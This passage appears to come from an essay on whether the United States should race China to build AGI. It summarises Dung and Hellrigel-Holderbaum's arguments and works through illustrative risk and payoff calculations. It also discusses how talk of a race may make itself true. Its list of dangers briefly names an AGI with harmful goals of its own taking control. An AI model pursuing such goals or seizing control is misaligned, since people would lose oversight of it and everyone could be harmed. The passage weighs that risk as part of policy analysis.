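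Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing narrowly, as conduct driven mainly by the aim of getting AGI before anyone else. They argue against racing, but they also strengthen the case for it with three arguments. AGI that does what people intend could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so slowing its development would delay those benefits. Safety researchers may need advanced models both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI could also slow safety research. If AI starts to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

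Their reply begins by accepting that AGI could give one country domination over the rest. Even then, they argue, the winner faces several separate dangers:

- The AGI could have harmful goals of its own and take control.
- Whoever controls it could use it to seize power, including at home.
- A rival could start a war to stop the project.
- Rapid change could bring down one institution after another until society could not recover.
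- People could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost control without any single disaster.

These dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others. Their risks also add up. If, for illustration, each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. If racing doubled each risk to 10%, the chance of at least one would be 41%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no such figures, and the dispute over racing is largely about how big these risks are.

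Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote that paper, add objections to Aschenbrenner's plan for using the lead. He assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China to attack first. He also assumes that an American government would then choose to use its lead to work on safety, though the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

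Both sides have to predict what China would do if the United States held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. This treats the rival's decision as unaffected by one's own, but they think racing makes a rival more likely to race. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China would race if the United States did. Racing then gives the United States an average payoff of 2.2, and holding back gives it more only if that would lower the chance of China racing to below about 27%.

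They chose those numbers to show an order of preference, so the 27% is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that if racing had no downsides beyond those in the table, American restraint would be worthwhile only if it had a large influence on China. The more dangerous racing is in itself, the less influence is needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would try to increase that influence through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

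### Whether the framing can make itself true

China could also start racing because Americans insist that it already is. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how this might happen. Officials cite a race to justify spending and restrictions, then point to the resulting data centres and export rules as evidence of a race that justifies more of both.

One study examined how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek after it released R1. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export limits. A congressional committee saw R1 as a sign that the controls had gaps. China's state news agency, Xinhua, saw it as proof that the controls had failed and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate. Each side treated the chip as a reason to continue its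 own policy. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

Liu and Widder's evidence shows how officials justified their decisions, but officials might have made the same decisions without talk of a race. Samm Sacks offers more direct evidence from an AI conference in Shanghai, which she was attending in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one conversation, but it shows how American talk of a race could weaken the people in Beijing most likely to oppose one.

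The new mention of AGI in the Five-Year Plan could be an early sign of such a change. It could equally reflect AI's progress, which has made people everywhere talk more about AGI. American export controls also gave China a strong reason to become self-sufficient, and would have done so even if American officials had never talked about a race.

The race argument has not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. In the spring of 2026, after a Senate panel that included two Chinese scientists, Scott Bessent wrote in response that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By November he was planning to exchange testing methods with Beijing, though that would not prevent a race if China decided to start one.

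If China decided to race, it would probably show in how the government managed its scarce chip supply. Beijing might take chips from commercial companies for a national AGI project, or drop its limits on Nvidia imports despite the harm to Chinese chipmakers. American officials would then probably say that China had been racing all along, even if it had acted partly in response to American policy.
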